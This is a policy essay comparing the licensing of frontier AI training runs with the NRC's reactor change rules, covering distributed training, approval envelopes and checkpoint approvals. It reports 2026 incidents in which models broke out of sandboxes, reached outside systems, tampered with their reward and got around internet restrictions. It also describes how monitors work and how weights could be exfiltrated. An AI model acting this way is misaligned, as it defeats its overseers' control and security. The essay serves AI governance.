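Joining the two halls doubles the size of the largest job the facility can run and cuts the time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP from 48 days to 24, even though it adds no accelerators and leaves total FLOP/s unchanged. A rule based on installed chips or total FLOP/s would miss this change, so the license needs a separate limit on the largest single job.

The operator could describe the project as a few new cables, which normally sounds minor at a reactor too. According to the Federal Register notice, adding components such as cabling or manual valves usually causes no more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of a malfunction. The NRC mentions one exception that fits this case, "a cross-connect between trains that is not suitably isolated". (Trains are duplicate sets of safety equipment, which owners keep separate so that one fault can't disable both.)

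The link would also affect isolation. The facility safety report allows at most 10 gigabytes a day to leave a cluster, and the two halls are separate clusters. To train one model together, they would have to exchange updates about as large as the model's weights. With 1,000 gigabytes of weights and a training step every ten seconds, ordinary methods would send about 100 gigabytes a second in each direction. The operator would therefore have to treat both halls and the cable between them as one isolated area, and show that nobody could reach the outside from any part of it.

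An operator might offer to install the link and leave it switched off. The advisory committee discussed a similar case, a vent that lets operators open a containment building before the pressure gets too high. Adding the vent doesn't change the building's pressure limit, but it creates a way to open a barrier that was previously closed. The committee wanted the NRC to review such changes beforehand, though the final rule's criterion on barriers still refers only to the design limit. A compute rule should follow the committee and treat the halls as joined if someone can join them by changing a software setting.

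Linking the halls for training should therefore need prior approval. If the cable carried only temperature readings to a shared control room, and the equipment physically could not send data the other way, the operator would need to record the change but not get approval for it.

A new network fabric inside one hall is easier to judge. Suppose faster switches leave the accelerators idle less often, so jobs achieve 50% of the rated speed instead of 40%. The hall then reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in 39 days instead of 48, although its rated speed is the same. The engineers should check whether the tests and monitors still work at the faster pace and, if so, keep a record of the check. The change would need the regulator's prior approval if the new switches also took over a security function.

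#### How slow does a link have to be?

Newer training methods make a speed cutoff an unreliable way to decide which links are too slow for training and can be added without approval. Executive Order 14110 used a cutoff of 100 gigabits per second.

In ordinary training, every group of accelerators exchanges updates after each step, so all of them wait for the slowest. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, lets each group train its own copy of the model for a while. If the shared weights are θ, and group *m* has changed its copy to θₘ after several steps, the groups combine their progress by averaging the differences:

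Δ = (1/*M*) × Σ (θ − θₘ),

where *M* is the number of groups. An algorithm then uses Δ to update the shared weights, and every group continues from there. In the version that Douillard and colleagues tested, the groups also send the model in 24 pieces, one per step, and a central program combines whatever has arrived without waiting for groups that have fallen behind.

This method matched ordinary training on standard tests for models of up to 9 billion parameters. For a 5-billion-parameter model, it needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth. The example link would then have to carry about 8 gigabits per second instead of 800, well below the cutoff in the executive order. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a run with a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

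The largest models have trillions of parameters, far more than the models in these experiments, and the method might work less well at that scale, although Douillard and colleagues found that it compared better with ordinary training as they scaled it up. A slow link also doesn't prevent theft, since someone could copy the full 1,000 gigabytes of weights in about 17 minutes at 8 gigabits per second.

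A better test is whether accelerators in both halls send updates to the same model over the link. If they do, they are working on one job, whatever the speed of the connection.

### Training across several sites

The halls don't have to be near each other. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer through optical fiber, so a thousand kilometers adds about 5 milliseconds to each message, but a training step can last several seconds.

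Companies are already building networks that connect AI data centers at different sites. In November 2025, Microsoft announced in *Infinite scale* a dedicated network joining its new AI data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta. The two sites are about 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft said that large training jobs were outgrowing the power and space available at one facility. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a Microsoft manager described the result as "a network of sites supporting that one job". Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026) wrote in *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* that Google could connect 134,000 of its own accelerators in a single data center, and more than a million across several sites.

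Those statements about what the networks can do come from companies selling the service. There is less public evidence of large runs that used distant sites. Epoch AI reports that Google split its training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings, and that NVIDIA tested a 340-billion-parameter model on two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis thinks Microsoft and OpenAI have worked out how to train across several data centers. He pointed to Microsoft's deals with fiber companies, which he put at more than $10 billion.

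Epoch AI also analyzed a much larger hypothetical case, a 10-gigawatt training run split among 23 data centers. Each would sit beside an existing gas power plant in the eastern US with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and 4,800 kilometers of fiber would connect them. Exchanging updates would take about 0.22 seconds for every five seconds of training, so a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. The network would cost around $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of the buildings. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large campuses while they can get the power, because distributed runs are harder to manage and have more points of failure.

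Licensing each site separately would work badly for such a run. If the law required a license only for sites above one gigawatt, none of the 23 sites would need one, although together they used ten gigawatts. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call this splitting "compute structuring". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that the name comes from dividing up bank transactions to avoid money-laundering checks, and that a developer could divide up its compute in the same way by renting from several cloud companies.

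Even if every site had a license, the safety functions at each site might not be enough to protect the weights. In ordinary data-parallel training, each site holds a complete copy of the weights. If each of the 23 sites has its own gateway with a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, a thief who took a different part from each site could copy all 1,000 gigabytes in under five days. Every site would have stayed within its limit, and the weekly check of the records could come too late.

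Halting a run is also harder. Douillard and colleagues designed their method so that the rest of a run continues when one group of accelerators fails, for example because a power supply breaks. If a regulator ordered one of eight sites to stop, the other seven would keep training and the run would only slow down. The halt command would have to reach the computers at every site, including those that combine the updates.

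Linked sites also make it easy to keep old chips in use. The same researchers trained a model on two different types of Google accelerator at once, and Microsoft's network connects its new sites to earlier supercomputers. An operator who replaced 120,000 chips with ones 2.5 times as fast could move the old ones to another building and link it to the halls. The largest job the operator could run would then be 3.5 times its original size instead of 2.5. An operator applying for a chip swap should therefore say where the old chips are going.

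Inspectors would probably need network records and the developer's own logs to find out whether two sites were working on the same model. They might also look for matching patterns in the sites' power use, since large training jobs make a data center's demand rise and fall. But Microsoft says it smooths out these swings to protect the electricity grid, partly by giving idle accelerators extra work and partly with energy storage.

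*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes Mueller's argument that AI compute is just distributed computing, so governing it would require an unrealistic degree of control over computers in general. The paper also calls the assumption that frontier training happens in large, identifiable data centers "increasingly fragile".

The argument is stronger against controlling all AI training than against licensing the largest runs. Volunteers and small companies can train over the internet, but Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* concludes that they are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade, even though their runs are growing about twentyfold a year. A company that links 23 data centers still has to buy millions of chips, arrange the power and lay thousands of kilometers of fiber, which would be hard to do secretly.

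It would be better to account for connected sites than to treat each building separately. A facility license should list every other site that the operator can connect for training, and adding a site to the list should need prior approval. The developer's authorization should limit the total size of a job across all sites and cloud companies, because only the developer is sure to know the total. Notice would probably be enough for a second site that had no accelerators and only stored encrypted backups, provided the keys stayed at the first site.

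### Would approval delay routine upgrades?

An operator could reasonably object that this process would be far too slow. An NRC amendment takes about a year. Epoch AI puts the price of a 72-chip rack from the generation before Rubin at about $3 million, so 120,000 chips would cost $5 billion. If the chips stay useful for five years, leaving them switched off for a year while waiting for approval would waste about $1 billion.

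The real loss should be smaller, because the operator could keep using the old chips or time its order to arrive near the end of the review. The operator could also install new equipment during the review and wait for approval to use it, as reactor owners can. But delay could make the facility less safe if the new chips had better security features. The regulator would also have a long queue of similar applications.

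The regulator could avoid most of these reviews by approving an envelope, a set of limits within which the operator may change the hardware without asking again. Reactor practice already has a basis for this. The Federal Register notice explains that a change can raise the actual value of some quantity without increasing the consequences, as long as the new value stays below the one assumed in the owner's analysis, because the analysis already covered the higher value.

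For the example facility, the envelope might look like this:

- Size: a total rated speed of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 16 bits, with separate limits for other formats.
- Largest job: up to 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s working on one model.
- Connectivity: one link between the halls, along a route the regulator has inspected, and no training link to any other site.
- Security: every chip must support attestation and the existing halt command.

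The operator could then replace all the chips with ones 2.5 times as fast, which would bring the total to exactly 3 × 10²⁰ and each hall to 1.5 × 10²⁰. Or it could keep the old chips and link the halls, which would make the largest job 1.2 × 10²⁰. Either change alone would need only notice and a record. But if the operator made both, the largest job would be 3 × 10²⁰, twice the limit, so the second change would need approval. If the operator kept the old chips and left the halls separate, it could make 23 additions of 4%, divided evenly between the halls, before needing approval.

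To get the envelope, the operator would have to show that its safeguards work at the outer limits rather than at the facility's present size. The monitors would need enough capacity for 2.5 times as many actions. The developer would have to finish each capability test within 1.9 days, or agree to pause training until it had the results. Having to pay for the extra safeguards first would discourage operators from asking for a much larger envelope than they need.

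The envelope only helps with changes that the regulator and operator can foresee, which is also the main limitation of the FDA's advance plans for medical software. Suppose the regulator and operator had assumed that training in 8-bit numbers would be twice as fast as in 16-bit, and had set the 8-bit limit at 6 × 10²⁰. If the operator installed 36,000 Rubin chips in each hall, the total at 16 bits would be 2.88 × 10²⁰, just under the 16-bit limit. At 8 bits it would be 1.26 × 10²¹, more than twice the limit. The operator would have to apply for approval, and should have to, because the original analysis didn't cover a facility that fast.

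A new chip can also meet every listed limit and still have a hidden fault, like the design error in San Onofre's steam generators. The operator should therefore run one rack of the new chips for a few weeks before replacing the rest, and send the results to the regulator with its notice.

The envelope should also expire, perhaps after two years. Training algorithms keep improving, so a fixed hardware limit allows more capable models over time. At renewal, the regulator could raise the limits if the safeguards had worked well, or lower them if the same hardware could now train a much more capable model.

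## Should a new frontier training run need approval?

An approved envelope limits the hardware, but a developer can start a very different kind of run on hardware well within those limits. For example, a developer might want to train its next model on the approved 100,000-accelerator cluster from the earlier examples, where the hardware hasn't changed in months. Would the new training run count as a change at all?

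On one reading, a new frontier training run isn't a change. The regulator licensed the cluster so that someone could train frontier models on it, just as the NRC licenses a reactor so that its owner can make electricity. A reactor owner doesn't apply 50.59 before running the plant for another month. If every run counted as a change, the operator would have to keep asking permission to do what it was already licensed to do.

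On the other reading, the run is a test or experiment that the safety report doesn't describe. Nobody has analysed what the new model can do, because it doesn't exist yet. During training, the model may also write programs and run them inside the facility.

The definition in the Code of Federal Regulations could support either reading, depending on the safety report. It covers any use of equipment that is outside the bounds of its design or inconsistent with the report's analyses. If a facility's safety report said only that "the cluster trains AI models", it would describe every future run. If its isolation analysis assumed that agents can't discover unknown flaws in the software that confines them, a run that produced a model able to do so would contradict that assumption. A regulator should require the second kind of report, because otherwise the developer could train that model without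 anyone revisiting the isolation analysis.

But a run that counts as an experiment doesn't automatically need approval. A reactor owner evaluates an undescribed experiment against the eight criteria, and needs an amendment only if the experiment *would* meet one of them. This means the owner doesn't have to disprove every remote possibility. Under the same test, though, a developer with no idea whether its next, unanalysed model could defeat the monitors could honestly write that nothing shows it would, and so avoid needing approval because it knew so little. A compute rule should therefore make the developer show that the run stays within the analysis.

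### Refueling a reactor with a new core

Reactor owners have a similar problem each time they refuel. Every year or two, the crew takes out the most depleted fuel, typically about a third of the core, adds fresh fuel and rearranges the rest. Nobody has run this exact core before, and it produces heat in a different pattern from the last one. Some operating limits therefore change, such as how far operators may insert certain control rods while the reactor is running.

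Those limits used to be in the technical specifications, so owners generally needed a license amendment for each fuel cycle. The NRC's *Removal of Cycle-Specific Parameter Limits from Technical Specifications* (1988) called this an unnecessary burden, because its reviewers were mainly confirming that the owner had calculated the new limits with an approved method and that the limits fitted the safety analysis. The NRC had already approved an alternative for the Oconee plant, and it now offered that alternative to every reactor owner.

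Under this arrangement, the technical specifications no longer contain the numbers. They name the approved methods for calculating them, and they still require the owner to operate within the results. A reload then goes roughly like this:

1. The owner designs the new core and calculates its operating limits with the named methods.
2. The owner checks that the core meets every applicable limit in the safety analysis, including limits on heat and stress in the fuel, on cooling, and on how the reactor behaves in the analysed accidents.
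3. Before the cycle starts, the owner records the operating limits in a document called the core operating limits report.
4. The owner sends the report to the NRC, which receives it for information and doesn't have to approve it.

One of the fixed limits concerns the shutdown margin, which measures how far the control rods can bring the reactor below the point where the chain reaction sustains itself. If the safety analysis requires at least 1% (an invented figure) and the approved method gives 1.4% for the new core, the owner can go ahead. If the method gives 0.8%, the owner has to rearrange the fuel. Lowering the requirement instead, or using a method the NRC hadn't approved, would normally require an amendment.

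An owner also needs one amendment to join the arrangement. In GSU's *Core Operating Limits Report Submittal*, for example, the owner of the River Bend plant asked to take the numbers out of its technical specifications and add the new report. In a 2007 notice, the NRC set out how owners of one make of reactor could treat another group of limits the same way.

In 1995 the NRC proposed to loosen this arrangement by letting owners who met certain criteria skip a submission showing that they were qualified to use a method it had already approved. The staff later dropped the idea, according to the NRC's *Issue 183 Cycle-Specific Parameter Limits in Technical Specifications*, partly over concerns about owners applying approved methods improperly. Cores that mixed different fuel designs had also become harder to analyse. A capability test, like a core calculation, can give a bad answer even when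 the method is good if the people using it don't understand it.

A developer could do something similar before each run. It would use approved methods to forecast the model's abilities, compare the forecast with fixed limits, and send the regulator a short report with the planned compute, the tools the agents will have and the test schedule. The regulator would already have approved the methods, so it wouldn't need to approve each run. But this works only if the methods can predict the things that make a run dangerous.

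### What can a developer predict?

A reactor owner can measure the fuel, calculate how the core will behave, and check the calculation at low power before returning the plant to full power. A developer would need to predict what the model will be able to do, how it will tend to behave, and whether the facility's safeguards will work against it.

The developer knows the planned compute before it starts, and it can often forecast the model's perplexity from smaller runs. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If a text has *N* tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model gave probability *pᵢ* to the token that actually came next at position *i*, then

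perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". OpenAI wants developers to use perplexity alongside other evaluations to define capability thresholds, and to show that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each one. In an earlier essay, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked developers to agree on which monitoring improvements each threshold would require, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

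Perplexity is probably the closest measure developers have today to something a regulator could use like a core calculation. But Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Because those techniques rely heavily on reinforcement learning, perplexity is more useful for pre-training, the first long stage in which a model learns from text, than for the later stage in which it learns to carry out tasks.

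Compute also becomes a worse guide to capability as training methods improve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in 2026. It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR's researchers thought help from AI explained much of the speedup.

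METR's estimate doesn't separate better methods from more compute, but it suggests that a fixed FLOP limit could go out of date sooner than its drafters expect. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given result every year, a model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 7.5 × 10²⁵ in two years. If methods improved twice as fast, the same drop would take one year.

#### Behavior is harder to predict than ability

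A newer and more capable model can behave worse than the one before it. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor. OpenAI hoped to run more reinforcement learning on the same base model, so it presumably thought it could fix the problem without repeating the pre-training.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment that isolates the effect of the later training. Reinforcement learning takes place in "environments", each of which contains a task, the software the model can use and a way of scoring the result. Some environments are faulty, so a model can get a high score by cheating. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments with this fault.

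In later cybersecurity simulations, the model tended to break out of its confinement and attack other systems, and it would also tamper with its own reward. The researchers ran the version from before this training through the same simulations, and it misbehaved far less. The only difference was the added practice on bad tasks. A FLOP count would record how much practice the model got, but not that the tasks taught it to cheat.

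Tests may also miss bad behavior that has already developed. After its models got into real computer systems, Anthropic said that its auditing before release hadn't warned it of such severe misalignment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that seeing no failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

A regulator could therefore use the refueling approach now for planned compute, the size of the weights and the tools agents will have. It might also use the approach for some abilities, with a generous allowance for error. There is no comparable method for behavior that the regulator could approve, so it would need evidence from the run itself.

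### Four possible triggers for approval

The facility safety report for the example cluster covers runs of up to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose the developer proposes these runs:

- A larger pre-training run: it would use 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, take about 174 days and follow the same methods as before.
- Long reinforcement learning: an existing model, which took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, would practise software tasks for two months with tools it has never had. This would add 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
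- An efficient run: with cleaner data and dozens of small improvements, the developer expects to get as much from 10²⁶ FLOP as it used to get from 4 × 10²⁶.

| Trigger | Larger pre-training run | Long reinforcement learning | Efficient run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute above 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Approval before the start | None | None |
| Forecast capability above what the safeguards can handle | Probably approval before the start | Approval only if the forecast covers skills learned through practice | Approval before the start, if the forecast is honest |
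| A new training method or more access to tools | None | Approval before the start | Probably none, since no single improvement looks new |
| Failure of a safeguard | Approval only after a failure | Approval only after a failure | Approval only after a failure |

The FLOP trigger is the easiest to check, but it covers only the first run. Even if the regulator counts the model's original training together with the reinforcement learning, the total is 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is below the threshold. The regulator could lower the threshold to 10²⁶, but then it would also have to review many runs that only repeat what other models have done.

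A capability trigger is closer to the real concern. Lehane (2026) said in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI wants to work with Congress on mandatory, "capability-based" national rules. But the developer would forecast the model's capabilities, and a low forecast would let it avoid a review. Edison faced the same temptation to avoid review with its steam generators.

The regulator could handle this by adding a developer's largest past forecasting error to its next forecast. Suppose a developer forecast that each of its last three models would score 40% on the test of dangerous knowledge, and they scored 41%, 46% and 55%. The largest error was 15 percentage points, so the regulator would treat a new forecast of 40% as 55%. That is over the limit of 50%, so the run would need approval. This would give the developer a reason to forecast accurately.

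The trigger for new methods and tools doesn't need a forecast, because the developer knows before a run starts whether agents will be able to run their own programs or work for days unsupervised. The difficulty is defining "new". By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could check them, so requiring approval for every new environment would have stopped the company's training.

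A short list of changes that need approval would work better. It might include any new route out of the facility, communication between agents that the developer meant to keep apart, and much longer periods of unsupervised work. It might also include training on a model's written reasoning, which Anthropic tries to avoid because it could teach the model to hide what it is thinking. In 2026 the company discovered that it had accidentally done this in a fraction of its runs. A list of planned changes wouldn't have caught those runs because nobody planned the change, and 50.59 often misses a reactor that has drifted from its safety report for the same reason.

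A safeguard failure is the clearest signal because something has already gone wrong, but it may come too late. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that it's a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. An agent could therefore keep working for up to an hour after the system first detected a problem, even on a cluster that halts within 60 seconds of an order.

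The best combination is probably the capability and tool triggers before a run and the failure trigger during it. A FLOP limit is still worth having as a backstop, because a developer's forecasts are likely to be least accurate for very large runs, which are furthest from anything the developer has tested.

### The training pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or reversed training several times, and none of the reasons they gave was a change of hardware.

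In Anthropic's first case, in February, the company noticed that a model in reinforcement learning was writing notes to an imaginary "reviewer" in its code, including on tasks that never mentioned one. The model was also adding many caveats to collect a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a saved copy of the model and changed the environments.

In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the system that runs them and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults ranging from broken tasks to opportunities for cheating. Each faulty environment had to pass a new review before the company used it again. Even so, Anthropic found that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

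A reactor owner would recognize this freeze, because the environments are a bit like operating procedures and Anthropic's staff had been changing them faster than anyone could screen the changes. Each new task probably looked harmless to whoever wrote it.

In July, OpenAI models escaped from a sealed test environment during an evaluation. The company immediately stopped running its frontier models in any research-cluster job that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided workload by workload what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs about the model's behavior and the safeguards.

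OpenAI had been monitoring the runs it considered most dangerous, but not every training run in which a model used tools. It extended the monitoring, which it estimated used about 20% as much compute as the activity being monitored. That is a lot of compute, and a developer short of it would be tempted to cut the monitoring. Under a compute license, that reduction would affect a safety function, so it would screen in even if the developer changed no hardware.

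Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks that summer, after its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests. The company told Axios that it wanted time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the confinement (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). By the end of August most of the training had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for human review.

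In September an OpenAI agent got around the company's internet restrictions during a training task and used a public chatbot. OpenAI paused its most capable models again, and resumed training in October with no internet access. Both pauses followed a failed safeguard. In August the company also began to require monitoring whenever Astra used tools, because it had decided that the model might have critical cyber abilities. It didn't mention passing a FLOP threshold in connection with the pauses or the monitoring requirement.

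In the last case, Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. The company said no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. It also began to require tightly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

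Almost all of this comes from the companies. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. The blogger still believes Anthropic delayed something, because it mentioned the delay in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But investors can't tell whether six weeks was long enough. A regulator with access to the training records could check both the dates and the security work.

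### Approval before a run

A regulator that wants to prevent a dangerous model from existing has to act before the developer trains it. The clearest reason to act that early is security, because thieves can steal the weights as soon as they exist. Anthropic's delay suggests that developers see the value of preparing first.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes requiring frontier developers to assess a new model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and when they release it, according to Mynavi News. An authority could block training or use that posed an unacceptable risk. This differs from 50.59 because the developer wouldn't need consent for each run.

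The main objection to approval at this stage is that the regulator would have little to review. The application would contain a plan, some forecasts and results from smaller models. A careful reviewer could check the security and the tools, but would mostly have to guess how the new model would behave.

The other problem is delay. Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because the leading US companies are usually within a few months of each other, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds a year, according to WPXI. A review that took a year, as the NRC's usually do, could use up the whole lead over Chinese developers. The finished review might also be useless, because the developer would have changed its methods while waiting.

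The refueling approach would avoid most of the delay. The regulator would approve the forecasting methods, the tests and the security once, and the developer would only have to send its report before each run within the limits. Runs outside the limits would need approval, preferably within a few weeks. OpenAI has suggested part of what this requires. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that the company wants international standards to create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence".

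### Approval at checkpoints

During a run, the regulator can examine the actual model while there is still time to stop training. Developers have experience with scheduled testing of this kind. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an early version of OpenAI's policy called for tests of dangerous capabilities at least every time effective compute doubled.

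The spacing of evaluations matters because abilities can appear quickly as compute grows. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites research in which in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. It argues that some other change in risk could happen within a threefold increase, which would be too fast for Anthropic's old fourfold interval but not for OpenAI's twofold one.

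However, a doubling schedule leaves long gaps between tests near the end of a run. On the example cluster, a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 87 days. If the developer tested at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it would train for the last 40 days without a test. Testing every 10²⁵ FLOP would avoid that gap but require 29 tests before the end. If the regulator took a week to approve each result, the reviews would add 203 days to the 87-day run.

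Instead of approving each result, the regulator could set the passing conditions beforehand, as the FDA does for medical software. The run would continue automatically as long as the model scored below 50% on the test of dangerous knowledge, the monitors missed no more than 2% of planted incidents, and testers hadn't found a way out. If the run failed any condition, the developer would have to stop it and get approval to resume.

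Compute used is a poor basis for scheduling tests during reinforcement learning, since a short period of training on bad tasks can change a model's behavior. The developer should test the model every few days during those runs, and whenever it adds an environment from the regulator's short list. It should also save copies of the model often. Anthropic lost only three days in February because it had a recent copy to return to. Restoring a copy can undo damage to a model in a way that isn't possible with a reactor core, but it can't undo what the model has already done outside the building.

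#### Safety cases for continuing a run

OpenAI's September proposal on safety cases for training fits this stage because it would require documentation before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. During training, it also evaluates how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behavior from a model's reasoning and actions.

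A developer can make a narrower claim to continue a run than to release a model. It only has to argue that it can train safely until the next checkpoint, in this facility and with these tools. It could support that with the latest test scores, the number of planted incidents the monitors missed, and the results of attempts to break out. The argument would expire at the next checkpoint, and the developer would have to update it with results from the new version of the model.

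It could also cover whether the run is safe, which a 50.59 evaluation leaves out. Comparing a change with an approved baseline is enough when that baseline is a reactor the NRC has studied thoroughly. When the model itself changes, the regulator may learn very little from a baseline that is three weeks old, and the developer needs to argue directly that the run is safe.

The developer would write the argument and produce most of the evidence while under pressure to keep an expensive cluster busy, so the regulator would have to choose some tests itself and keep them secret until it ran them. Otherwise, the developer could train its model on similar tasks, perhaps without meaning to, and a passing score would mean much less.

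### Approval only before use

The case for waiting until training ends is that the regulator can then examine the finished model. Developers could train as many experimental models as they liked, and the regulator wouldn't spend time on models that nobody used.

The 2026 pauses are strong evidence against this answer, because OpenAI's agents had reached outside systems during research and training. The answer would be good if models were harmless until someone released them. Developers had partly recognized the problem before the pauses. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, and during development as well for those that reached "Critical".

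The definition of "use" would have to include internal use, or a company could use an unreviewed model to help design its successor. OpenAI already requires a safety review before employees start using a research model for practical work, and another before external release. A compute license could make the first review a legal requirement and let the regulator see the results.

Amodei would go further and make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which exempts safety and security research. Tech Trenches objects that the company decides which work counts as safety research. That is a fair criticism of a voluntary rule, but if the wait were a license condition, inspectors could check which teams had used the model and for what.

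Approval before use is worth adding to the checks during training. Once the model is trained, a year-long review would be easiest to justify on the evidence but also hardest to enforce, because the company would have to leave its model unused while its rivals released theirs.

### Secrecy and expertise

A developer applying for approval would have to reveal its methods, planned compute and security weaknesses. If its filings were as public as a reactor owner's, rivals and thieves would read them.

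The regulator could keep the details confidential and publish only its decision, the limits and the general reasons, but the public would find it harder to challenge a bad approval. Publishing more figures wouldn't make up for that. OpenAI released its models' perplexity values to help establish a common measure, but they come from its own internal code and outsiders can't verify them, according to InfoCom. Amodei's proposal to give independent evaluators access close to that of employees would help more, because the evaluators could check the figures without publishing them.

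Expertise is a harder problem because the people who best understand frontier training mostly work for the companies. An agency could end up approving whatever it didn't understand. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also thinks large companies would write the rules and keep smaller ones out.

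The agency could be useful without knowing as much as the developer. At San Onofre, a reviewer could have questioned the unusual steam conditions without rebuilding the computer model. Approving methods rather than individual runs would also let a small expert staff focus on the few questions that affect every run.

Le Pogam's point about who writes the rules is harder to answer. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form their own standards body by early 2027, as thezvi reports, and a new agency would probably borrow from that body's work. The NRC also relied on an industry manual for 50.59, but its staff could read an earlier edition and tell the industry that parts were unacceptable. An agency that couldn't do that shouldn't let developers approve their own training runs, even if the manual looked good.
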